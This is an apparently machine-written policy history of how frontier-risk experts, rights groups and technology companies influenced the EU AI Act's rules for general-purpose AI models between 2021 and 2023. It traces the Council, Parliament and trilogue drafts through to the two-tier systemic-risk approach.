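# Frontier-risk experts and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

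## The AI Act, its law-makers and the experts who sought to shape it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as marking exams or sorting job applications. A smaller part concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The provider of such a model, meaning the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market, generally has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, mitigate risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. These extra duties address "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes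 that a model belongs to this tier once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

The first draft of the Act, in April 2021, contained no duties for general-purpose AI models. Over the next few years, frontier-risk experts pressed for rules on the models themselves. These researchers and advocates are mainly concerned with large-scale harm from the most capable AI models, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Some of them later helped to write the Code of Practice that spells the rules out. It is hard to tell how much they shaped the rules, because ChatGPT appeared halfway through the negotiations, other groups wanted some of the same provisions for different reasons, and the decisive bargaining took place in private.

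### From proposal to law

An EU law normally starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive. The European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council, made up of the member states' governments, each examine the proposal and may amend it. It becomes law only if both agree on the same text. The Council of the EU's guide, *The ordinary legislative procedure*, explains that within the Council, a working party of national experts handles technical points and the member states' ambassadors deal with politically sensitive ones. The Council may then agree on a "general approach", which states its political position, usually before Parliament votes on its own.

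Parliament and the Council reconcile their positions in trilogues, informal negotiations that the Commission also attends. The rapporteur, the member in charge of the file, leads Parliament's team. The country holding the Council presidency, which rotates every six months, negotiates for the governments. Both institutions must still approve the outcome, but little can change by then because any amendment would reopen the deal. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) cites the EU court's finding that the legislators mostly adopt trilogue agreements without substantial amendment. It counts 973 trilogue meetings in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, when the AI Act passed.

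This procedure can produce several kinds of legal instrument. A regulation applies directly in every member state once it is in force, according to the Library of Congress's note on the proposal (2021). A directive sets a binding goal but leaves each country to write its own law, while a recommendation is not binding, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry. Guidelines are also weaker than a regulation. The Commission uses them to explain how it interprets the law and can revise them without going back to Parliament. Providers do not have to sign the Code of Practice, but according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the political agreement of December 2023, a provider in the systemic-risk tier that does not adhere to an approved code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

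Undoing a duty in a regulation therefore takes a new legislative act, with all the steps above. This makes legislation attractive to anyone who fears that a later government will drop a policy. The protection is weaker for some of the Act's technical details, such as the compute threshold, which the Commission can adjust through delegated acts without a full new law.

### A law about uses

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI by what people would use it for. It banned a few practices outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. The next level covered high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, robot-assisted surgery, evaluating evidence for the police and checking travel documents. A company selling AI for these uses would have to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. A third level, which included systems that interact with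 people or generate manipulated images, carried only transparency duties. Everything else, including spam filters and video games, faced no new obligations. The European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), places the vast majority of AI systems in this last group, and the Commission estimated that high-risk applications would make up no more than 5 to 15 percent of the total.

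The European Commission's proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), centred on a system's "intended purpose", which it defined as the use the provider has in mind, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The idea comes from product safety law. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, illustrate it with geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders lay in the ground. The same fabric has to meet one European standard under a road and a different one in a dam. The purpose of an AI system likewise determined whether it was high-risk and how accurate it had to be, and its provider did not have to test it beyond what that purpose required.

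This works for a program that ranks CVs but not for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in June 2020, ten months before the proposal, because GPT-3 had no single intended purpose. Under the 2021 text, a model like that carried no high-risk duties until somebody built it into a product for a listed use. The duties then fell on the maker of the product, and the model's developer only had to cooperate. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces this to an assumption that product makers would get the information they needed from their suppliers, at a time when the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind.

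The Commission could not easily have closed the gap later either. Article 7 of the proposal allowed it to add high-risk uses, but only within the eight areas already listed, such as education, employment and law enforcement. The proposal required providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" only for systems that already counted as high-risk. The high-risk rules did not cover a general chatbot's help with a weapon, the kind of harm that frontier-risk experts worry about.

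Boine and Rolnick attribute the gap to timing and habit. The proposal followed a Commission white paper of February 2020, whose few concrete examples of harm were biased predictions of reoffending and biased facial recognition. Both were well-documented problems of narrow systems, and the Commission kept the white paper's approach even though general models were already on the market. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) agree in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a model without a specific purpose is hard to place in any of the four risk levels.

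The later dispute over rules for models was partly about what "risk-based" means. Opponents argued that risk belongs to a use, so duties on a model as such would breach the Act's logic. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argues that such duties are justified because a systemic risk, by its nature, is not confined to one application. This seems the better reading of what risk regulation is for, although opponents could quote plenty of wording from the 2021 text.

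### Who wanted what

The most visible organisation among the frontier-risk experts was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose stated aim is to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies". The institute says it commented on the white paper and published an open letter from European AI researchers before the Commission had released a draft. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, also worked on the Act. The best-known academic in the group is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern deep learning. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a recurring scientific assessment of risks from general-purpose AI. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) points out that he also chaired one of the working groups for the Code of Practice.

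Rights groups are organisations concerned mainly with discrimination, surveillance, consumer harm and other effects of AI on fundamental rights. They include European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights organisations, and, from the United States, the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute. They and the frontier-risk experts agreed on one central point, that the companies developing general-purpose AI models should have binding duties. A policy brief led by researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, among others, argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and must not be exempt from the Act. More than 50 organisations and individuals joined them. On the frontier-risk side, the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* also rejected an exemption, and called voluntary codes of conduct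 weak substitutes for mandatory rules.

Rights groups and frontier-risk experts differed over which harms the duties for general-purpose AI should address. For a rights group, the typical victim is someone an AI system has wrongly refused a job or a benefit, and the remedies are better data, transparency and a right to complain. Frontier-risk experts worry about what a model could enable at its most capable, so they want tests for dangerous capabilities and strong security around the model. This difference also affects which models a law should cover. The AI Now brief treated general-purpose AI as an expansive category, which is hard to reconcile with a special tier for the few largest models.

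Some critics go further. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that enthusiasm for AI safety shifted the Act's focus away from structural harms to people. It cites a change in how the word "safety" was used. In the 2021 proposal, the word referred to components whose failure could injure someone, and by December 2023 it referred more to the AI itself. This change is consistent with influence by safety researchers, but it is weak evidence that concern about structural harms was displaced. The proposal banned four kinds of practice, while the adopted Act banned eight, and the additions, such as emotion recognition at work and untargeted scraping of facial images, address concerns about rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine banned practices.

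The camps also overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Bengio's project, lists both The Future Society and the Mozilla Foundation among its civil-society reviewers, and its industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The large US companies had the most at stake, since they develop most of the models that the strictest rules would cover. The fullest accounts of their lobbying come from opponents. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, describes a covert effort to weaken the Act; her publisher, Corporate Europe Observatory, campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. An article in Social Europe calls the appeal to a risk-based approach a "Big Tech talking point" for keeping model development out of the law. These sources are more useful for learning what companies asked for and whom they met than for judging how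 much difference the lobbying made. In 2025 the US government also became involved. Meyer (2025) reports that lawmakers who had helped to shape the Act feared that pressure from the companies and the Trump administration would weaken it.

European model developers were far smaller. The most important two were Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, whose home governments had an industrial interest in their success. Those governments acted through the Council, which had no single view on general-purpose AI. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the Council's December 2022 position as a compromise that left the details for later and so avoided a clash between member states.

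### Testing for influence

Political scientists call a group whose influence rests on expertise an epistemic community. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy-makers need. Its members share values, beliefs about causes and effects, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

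Haas expects such communities to matter most when officials face a technical problem they do not understand and turn to specialists to interpret it. Their influence lasts longer if they also gain positions inside the administration. He adds that how far governments follow the experts still depends on the distribution of power. Frontier-risk experts plainly share values and a policy project, but it is less clear that they have the standing Haas describes, because other AI researchers dispute both their evidence and their priorities.

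Influence is difficult to measure. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, describes influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with their preferences, and reviews how researchers try to detect it. His discussion suggests three tests for the claim that frontier-risk experts shaped the Act.

- **Access.** Were they heard? Meetings, consultation responses and appointments are the evidence. Access makes influence possible but does not establish it, and Dür warns against inferring influence from the amount of lobbying. The Commission may anticipate what farmers will accept, for example, so that farm groups hardly need to lobby at all.
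- **Textual match.** Did their wording, or a device they had proposed, appear in the law? This is usually checkable, since drafts and position papers carry dates. Used alone it tends to give a group too much credit, because others may have wanted the same thing.
- **Counterfactual.** Would it have happened anyway? An answer has to deal with the rival explanations, including public opinion, events, and the preferences of the officials themselves. It also has to allow for defensive success. A group that gains nothing new may still have prevented something worse.

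The counterfactual test is the hardest to apply, especially to trilogues. Negotiators work from a constantly revised table with a column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. Del Monte reports the EU court's observation that there are no detailed and uniform minutes. Citizens can request the tables, and the court has ruled that the institutions may refuse only with good reason, but the tables show what changed and rarely who persuaded whom. Dür points out that researchers who insist on documenting every step will therefore tend to underestimate influence. Interviews only partly fill the gap, since lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate or hide their role and officials like to appear independent.

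A good deal of the argument therefore depends on the order of events. For instance, a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2021) contained an article on general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, although Boine and Rolnick write that policy-makers recognised the gap in the Act after that release. ChatGPT cannot explain why the subject came up, though it may well explain how far Parliament went in 2023. Most of the dates to August 2025 in the following timeline come from Gstrein and colleagues.

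| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| Late 2021 | The Slovenian Council presidency circulates a text with an article on general-purpose AI |
| First half of 2022 | The French presidency drafts a separate title on general-purpose AI |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its general approach |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, with duties for "foundation models", its term for roughly the same technology |
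| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for foundation models |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament, then the Council, approve the Act |
| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans take effect |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
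| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
| July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postpones many of the Act's other duties, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original date for full application of the Act |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, takes effect |

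## The campaign to cover general-purpose AI, 2021–2022

The first Council text to mention general-purpose AI did so to exempt it. In October 2021 Slovenia, which then held the presidency, asked the member states for written comments on the first 29 articles of the proposal, and 18 replied. Its progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), describes the partial compromise text that followed, which included a new article, 52a, on AI systems that can serve many different purposes.

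Under Article 52a, a company could sell a general-purpose system without the Act applying to it. Anyone who then gave the system a purpose the Act regulated, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would count as the provider and have to meet the Act's requirements. The presidency reasoned that the original developer might have little or no influence over compliance once another company had integrated the system. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying recital, under which general-purpose systems had no "intended purpose" within the meaning of the Act, so selling one should trigger no requirements.

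The Commission's proposal had left out developers of general models mostly by not mentioning them. According to Council minutes obtained by Schyns, the Commission at first considered a definition of general-purpose AI unnecessary because the Act regulated only high-risk uses. The Slovenian Article 52a would have made the omission explicit, but it also gave critics of the exemption a definition to work with and a specific provision to amend.

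### The Future of Life Institute's amendments

The Future of Life Institute wanted the opposite rule. According to Jones (2022) in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, the institute had argued for covering general-purpose AI ever since the Commission published its draft, and had warned in Wired that an omission would let "increasingly transformative technologies" escape scrutiny. The institute made its detailed proposal in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022), a short paper that took the Slovenian article as its starting point.

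The institute defined a general-purpose AI system as one that can perform generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, question answering and translation, and "is able to have multiple intended and unintended purposes". A program that looks for signs of skin cancer has one intended purpose. A general-purpose system can have many, including some that its developer never planned, so the definition depended on what a system could do, regardless of what its developer intended.

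Most of the institute's reasons were about fairness between companies and the reliability of products. Citing ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, it argued that an exemption would leave the whole burden of compliance on the companies that build on these models. Small European firms might find it impossible to make a large American model comply, and so lose access to the technology. A flaw in one model could also spread to many products at once. The institute cited research that found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, and other work in which language models produced extremist content or revealed personal data. It also argued that the law should cover these systems by default because software can spread to new fields much faster than the EU can pass laws.

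The paper does not mention weapons or loss of human control. A rights group or a small-business association could have used the same examples. Jones comes closer to the institute's longer-term concern when he writes that the rules could reduce current risks and encourage "a culture of safety" as systems become more powerful.

The definition was to go into Article 3, and the duties into three new articles. Article 4a required developers to meet the Act's standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". Developers also had to assess foreseeable misuse, give safety information to customers, check regularly for new risks and register their systems in an EU database. Under Article 4b, an independent body would examine the developer's quality management and technical documentation before the system went on sale.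 Article 4c treated the developer as the provider in most cases, although a company that adapted the system could become a provider too.

These duties would have applied to every general-purpose system. The paper included a graph of the computation used to train some of the best-known systems, but it did not propose a compute threshold or a stricter tier for the largest models.

### What the French presidency proposed

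France took over the presidency in January 2022. On 13 May it circulated the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), which replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. If a general-purpose system might be used for a high-risk purpose, its developer would have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, instructions for users, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The draft left out the requirements on record-keeping and human oversight, which depend heavily on how a customer sets the system up.

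The French draft also dealt with the problem that these systems have no fixed purpose. Wherever the applicable rules referred to a system's "intended purpose", the term would mean its possible use as a high-risk system or as a component of one. This removed the legal ground for the Slovenian exemption.

The duties did not apply to small and medium-sized companies. They also did not apply to a developer that explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A developer that learned of statistically significant trends of misuse had to take measures to prevent further misuse.

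| | Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | Future of Life Institute, May 2022 | French presidency, May 2022 | Council position, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition depends on | What the system can do | What the system can do, including unintended uses | What the provider intends the system to do | What the provider intends the system to do |
| Requirements for the developer | None | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full; other high-risk requirements as far as possible | Most high-risk requirements, if high-risk use is possible | All high-risk requirements, if high-risk use is possible, once the Commission has adapted them |
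| Who checks compliance | Nobody | An independent body | The developer | The developer |
| Can a developer opt out by excluding high-risk uses? | Not needed | No | Yes, in good faith | Yes, in good faith |

The French text gave developers of general models duties of their own, matching the institute's position on the main question. It also applied the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity standards that the institute had put first. The most important omission was the independent check. The French draft instead used "internal control", in which the developer assesses its own compliance. The opt-out was also potentially large. A developer could try to escape the duties with a sentence in its instructions, and the authorities would then have to show bad faith or a reason to expect misuse.

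The French text covered systems that the provider intended to perform general functions, while the institute's definition had included unintended purposes. The difference mattered particularly to frontier-risk experts because a model's most dangerous abilities may well be ones that nobody planned. The French duties also applied only if a system might be used in one of the Act's high-risk areas, so the rules still did not cover help with a weapon.

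### The case against duties for developers

The large AI companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever puts a model to a risky use. Schyns reports that Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, made this case in April 2022 at a Politico conference that Google sponsored. Google later complained to the Commission that the French draft "completely shifts the burden" to developers of general-purpose AI. In a paper of 11 July, the company wrote that such systems are not themselves high-risk and that developers would find the rules on data, human oversight and transparency difficult or impossible to meet in practice.

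Microsoft went further in an open letter to the Czech presidency, which had taken over from France in July. According to Schyns, the company saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI. It argued that a developer who does not know what a tool is for cannot comply with any of the high-risk requirements.

OpenAI took a similar position in an unpublished paper it sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. Time revealed the paper in June 2023. The Verge Today's *Openai lobbied eu ai act artificial intelligence regulations* quotes its main claim: "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". OpenAI accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways, but wanted the obligations to apply only to companies that did so.

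The US government made the same argument in its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), an informal position paper without official status. It objected that the draft took no account of how much control a developer had over high-risk uses. The government argued that developers often cannot see where a customer deploys their system, so requiring all of them to manage those risks would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". It also worried that the duty to cooperate with customers could force companies to disclose trade secrets. Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* reports that the paper went to selected officials in EU capitals and the Commission, and repeated much of the feedback Washington had sent in March.

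Smaller companies were divided. In a September letter, BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft helped to found, urged the EU institutions to reject the rules, arguing that they would discourage AI development in Europe. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, signed the letter. Schyns reports that the European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign because exempting the developers would shift compliance costs to those members.

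The companies had a reasonable point about some requirements. A developer cannot design human oversight for a hospital or police force it knows nothing about, and the French draft had already left that requirement out. Microsoft's claim that a developer could comply with none of the requirements is much harder to accept, because a developer can document how it trained a model, test it for common failures and protect it against attack without knowing every customer.

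The companies stressed that a developer cannot see how customers use its model, while the institute pointed out that customers cannot examine the model's inner workings. Both points are true, which favours splitting the duties between developers and customers. The French draft attempted this by also requiring developers to give customers the information they needed to comply.

### What the Council adopted

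In June 2022 the incoming Czech presidency did not expect general-purpose AI to be one of the main obstacles to agreement. The Council of the EU's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022) listed four outstanding issues: the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, enforcement, and the exclusion of national security. However, according to minutes that Schyns obtained of a meeting on 17 May, some governments had welcomed the French articles and others had insisted that the Act should not cover general-purpose AI.

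The Czech presidency kept the articles but postponed their effect. The final text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), extended Article 4b to all the high-risk requirements, including the two that France had left out. But none would apply until the Commission adopted an implementing act, which fills in the details of a law. The Commission had to do this within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment, and adapt the requirements to what was technically feasible and to the way companies build on each other's systems. The Council noted that this procedure gave member states the final say.

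Schyns describes the result as a postponement and counts it as a win for the large technology companies. That seems about half right. Microsoft had wanted no section on general-purpose AI, but the Council adopted one that committed the EU to regulating developers. However, the content of the duties was open again, so the companies would have another chance to influence it.

It is also unclear how far the lobbying caused the delay. The timing is consistent with Google's July paper having contributed, but the governments that had objected in May may have wanted a compromise anyway. The US paper probably came too late to have started the change. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) dates it to 24 October and Euractiv to October, although Schyns places it in September. The Council of the EU (2022) had by then issued the second part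 of the Czech presidency's third draft, for discussion on 29 September, with changes to Article 4b(1) meant to tailor the requirements. The US paper describes that part as forthcoming, so it was either written before the end of September or based on an old draft.

The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Council's rules for general-purpose AI on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. They agreed to send the text to the ministers without changes. The first version of Article 4b was more than six months old by then. BusinessEurope (2022), the main European employers' federation, objected to the "broad regulation" of general-purpose AI in a statement on the Council text published on 30 November, the day of the launch. Some later accounts link the rules to ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) dates them to "just after the launch of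 ChatGPT", which is true of the ministers' vote on 6 December.

ChatGPT is a better explanation for why Parliament then drew up separate rules for foundation models. Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023.

### How much credit the institute deserves

The Future of Life Institute saw the French draft as its own success and announced it in its newsletter under the heading "France backs major FLI position". In a November 2022 profile, Politico also judged the institute effective, but reported a worry that it was diverting attention from present harms. The May paper gives little support to that worry, since nearly all of its examples were present harms, but the worry could still be true of the institute's wider agenda.

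The institute had access to Parliament. Jones reports that shortly before the French proposal, it held a workshop on general-purpose AI for parliamentary assistants with Lilian Edwards of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI. In January 2023, Schyns compiled a list of the ten organisations with the most recorded meetings with members of Parliament on AI, and the institute was not among them. Google led with 28 meetings, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18, and European Digital Rights had 11. But these records leave out meetings with assistants, and one assistant told Schyns that assistants and political advisers do the actual drafting.

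Access to the Council, where the French text came from, is harder to establish. Its diplomats did not have to declare meetings with lobbyists, and the institute's newsletter mentions no contact with French officials.

The similar wording is also weaker evidence than it looks. The institute's definition and the French one list nearly the same functions in the same order, from image and speech recognition to translation, but that list was already in the Slovenian recital. The article numbers don't show that France copied the institute either. The institute mentioned in its paper that the presidency was considering moving the Slovenian article to 4a, so it was following the presidency's numbering. It also described France as still reviewing the governments' comments, in the same month that France issued its text. If the institute influenced that text, it was probably through its earlier lobbying.

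Others also pushed for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. The institute took its main economic argument from ALLAI, and credited Axel Voss, a German conservative member of Parliament, with proposing a version of its Article 3 recommendation in a draft opinion. The Greens and the Left wanted to class every AI system with undetermined uses as high-risk, which was stricter than the institute's proposal. The French presidency had an economic motive too, since duties on developers would fall mainly on American companies, and its draft exempted smaller firms.

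Rights groups are a less convincing explanation for the Council's text than for Parliament's. Their representatives told Schyns that Parliament was more receptive to them than the Council. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections* describes a joint appeal to the Czech minister in charge, Ivan Bartoš, which criticised the Council's draft for failing to protect people from harmful applications of AI. The appeal was mainly about uses of AI, whereas the institute was campaigning for duties on the developers of general-purpose systems.

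The institute probably helped turn a proposed exemption into a proposed set of duties, mainly by making its case early and with arguments that smaller companies and rights groups could also support. Many others wanted duties for developers, so some might well have appeared without the institute. There is little sign that it determined the content of those duties, because the Council adopted neither the independent assessment nor the broader definition that distinguished the institute's proposal.

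## From one set of rules for all foundation models to two tiers, 2023

Parliament worked more slowly than the Council and was still drafting its position when ChatGPT appeared. In April 2023, twelve members working on the Act wrote that it needed additional rules for "powerful general purpose AI systems", according to ETCentric's *EU Considers Technology Updates for Next Draft of the AI Act*. Dragoș Tudorache, who led the work in Parliament with Brando Benifei, described a plan with three layers: responsibilities for companies along the supply chain, safeguards for foundation models, and rules on the content that generative models such as ChatGPT produce. The layers divided the rules by subject, and none applied specifically to the most capable models.

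### What Parliament required of every foundation model

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) reports. Most of the new duties were in Article 28b, which applied to all foundation models. Parliament's text defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

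Before releasing such a model, a provider had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It had to involve independent experts in this work and document any risks it could not mitigate. Other duties covered the quality of the training data, energy use, cybersecurity, instructions for companies building on the model, and registration in an EU database. Providers of generative models also had to disclose that content was AI-generated, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

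According to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), Article 28b bound only the providers of foundation models, whether or not they charged for them. Other parts of the Act might still apply to companies that used the models. The law firm Fieldfisher thought the May 2023 version was so demanding that models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately.

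The Council's rules had depended on whether a system might be used in one of the Act's high-risk areas. Article 28b of Parliament's text dropped that condition and required providers to consider any foreseeable risk to health or safety. Such risks could include help with making a weapon, so the text could cover the harms that most concerned frontier-risk experts.

Parliament's text also contained the beginnings of a compute threshold. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) points to two provisions. One required providers to report the computing power they had used for training, and the other required the planned AI Office to issue guidelines on when training a foundation model counts as a "large training run". A large training run would not have brought extra duties, but a regulator would have known how much compute each model had used and would have had a reason to set a numerical threshold.

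### The case for covering all general-purpose AI

The AI Now Institute's April brief argued that some risks arise while a company develops a model and cannot be effectively fixed by the businesses building on it, so developers must answer for their data and design choices. The institute also warned that a standard legal disclaimer should not let developers escape responsibility, an objection to the opt-out in the Council's text. It wanted the law to cover much more than chatbots and recommended the Council's definition of general-purpose AI as a template.

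The Mozilla Foundation, one of the groups behind the brief, repeated several of these points to Parliament's negotiators in August. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023) puts the number of signatories at more than 60 experts and 12 institutions, whereas the AI Now Institute counted over 50 in all. The letter supported Article 28b but criticised its definition for considering only training data and not model size or training compute, since a developer can also make a model more capable by making it larger.

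The Future of Life Institute had reached a wider audience in March with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The letter also called on governments to require audits and to track highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead the AI Now brief, co-wrote a statement criticising the letter for its focus on hypothetical future risks.

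The twelve members of Parliament wrote their own letter less than a month after the institute's pause letter. The institute's letter may have helped draw their attention to the most powerful models, but the release of GPT-4 alone could have done so.

The institute's recommendations for the trilogues followed in July. Its paper of May 2022 had not mentioned weapons, but Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, warned that general-purpose systems could make it cheap for non-state groups to develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons. They wanted the Act to cover systems that can act in the world or plan over long periods, as well as chatbots. They repeated the institute's call for an outside assessment of each provider, and also asked for:

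- "know your customer" checks, in which a provider finds out what other companies intend to do with its system and cuts off access if necessary
- an end to the opt-out for providers that exclude high-risk uses
- duties in the Act itself, so that they would not have to wait for a later implementing act.

Brakel and Uuk supported Article 28b but wanted it to apply to all general-purpose AI systems. They feared that a separate category for foundation models would encourage developers to sell only finished products and not let smaller companies build on their systems. By their reading, Claude already fell outside Parliament's category because Anthropic offered it only as a stand-alone product.

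The institute therefore preferred the Council's single category. It objected to rules that depend on how a company sells its system, which is different from opposing stricter duties for the most capable models. But the paper did not propose a separate tier for those models, so it is poor evidence that the tier was the institute's idea.

### How the tiers developed

The stricter tier took shape between early October and early November, more than three months after Parliament had voted for uniform duties.

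| Date in 2023 | Proposal | Who would have stricter duties? | How would regulators identify them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Parliament's position | Nobody; the main duties covered all foundation models | Not needed |
| 2–3 October | The Commission's oral suggestion | Models and systems with "significant impact" | Undecided, possibly by size |
| 17 October | The Spanish presidency's paper | "Very capable" foundation models, and general-purpose systems with many users | Training compute for models, user numbers for systems |
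| By 7 November | The presidency's draft | "High-impact" foundation models | Criteria still to be settled |
| 8 November | The co-rapporteurs' reply | "High-impact" foundation models | Amount of training data, number of parameters, training compute and benchmark results |

The Commission reportedly suggested two tiers of rules for foundation models. A set of good practices, such as documentation and testing, would apply to every model, and those with significant impact might also be subject to evaluations or outside audits. This account comes from Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023), which quotes a newsletter quoting the news service Contexte, whose sources were unnamed.

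By 6 October, negotiators from Parliament, the Commission and the member states were backing a two-tier plan, although nobody had yet written it down. Bloomberg's *Biggest AI Systems Poised for Stricter Set of EU Rules* (2023) compares it to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which applies some duties to all platforms and its strictest ones to the largest. The negotiators wanted to address concerns about powerful models without overburdening start-ups.

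In a more detailed paper of 17 October, the Spanish presidency proposed that all providers document their models and training, evaluate the models against benchmarks and carry out internal red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to InCyber, very capable models would also undergo testing by outside experts before launch and regular audits afterwards.

A further tier covered general-purpose systems with more than 10,000 business users or 45 million end users in the EU. Their providers would have to assess and mitigate risks. Techzine's *AI Act takes shape* adds that the EU could also have placed systems with fewer users in this tier. The user numbers match those in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, so this part of the proposal probably came from that law. The paper did not give a figure for compute.

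The three institutions appeared to agree on a tiered approach at the trilogue of 24 October. The presidency then drafted obligations for foundation models, additional obligations for "high-impact" models, and an enforcement plan. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) explains that the Commission alone would investigate providers, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could demand access to a model. It could leave audits to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers. Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* describes a scientific panel that would advise on high-impact models and monitor safety concerns. The final Act also has such a panel.

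On 8 November, Tudorache and Benifei sent other members of Parliament their reaction, which Euractiv describes as the first set of criteria for identifying the most powerful models. By then Parliament's own negotiators were discussing where to draw the line between tiers, so they had accepted that there would be tiers.

### Who had the idea first

Several people had proposed tiers, or something similar, before October. Open Future, which supports open-source development, thought the Commission's suggestion resembled its own July policy paper. The paper was part of an effort by open-source organisations, whose main concern was to protect small developers by securing lighter duties for them. Frontier-risk experts also had reason to accept this if the most capable models stayed under strict rules.

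The German legal scholar Philipp Hacker had proposed three layers of duties: minimum standards for all large generative models, stricter rules for high-risk uses, and cooperation along the supply chain. His proposal was closer to Tudorache's plan of April 2023 than to the October proposals because its layers did not depend on a model's capability.

*Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, a 2023 paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, recommended full obligations for "systemic" foundation models and lighter ones for the rest. It argued that the developers of systemic models could better afford to comply, and that a failure by a small firm with few customers would do less harm. It suggested identifying systemic models partly by training compute, and cited the Digital Services Act as a precedent.

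Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* acknowledges comments from Kai Zenner, whom it calls one of the Act's co-architects in Parliament, and cites a forthcoming article by him as a source of possible criteria for distinguishing between foundation models. At least one person involved in drafting Parliament's text was therefore thinking about this distinction, so the idea is less likely to have reached the negotiators only from campaigners.

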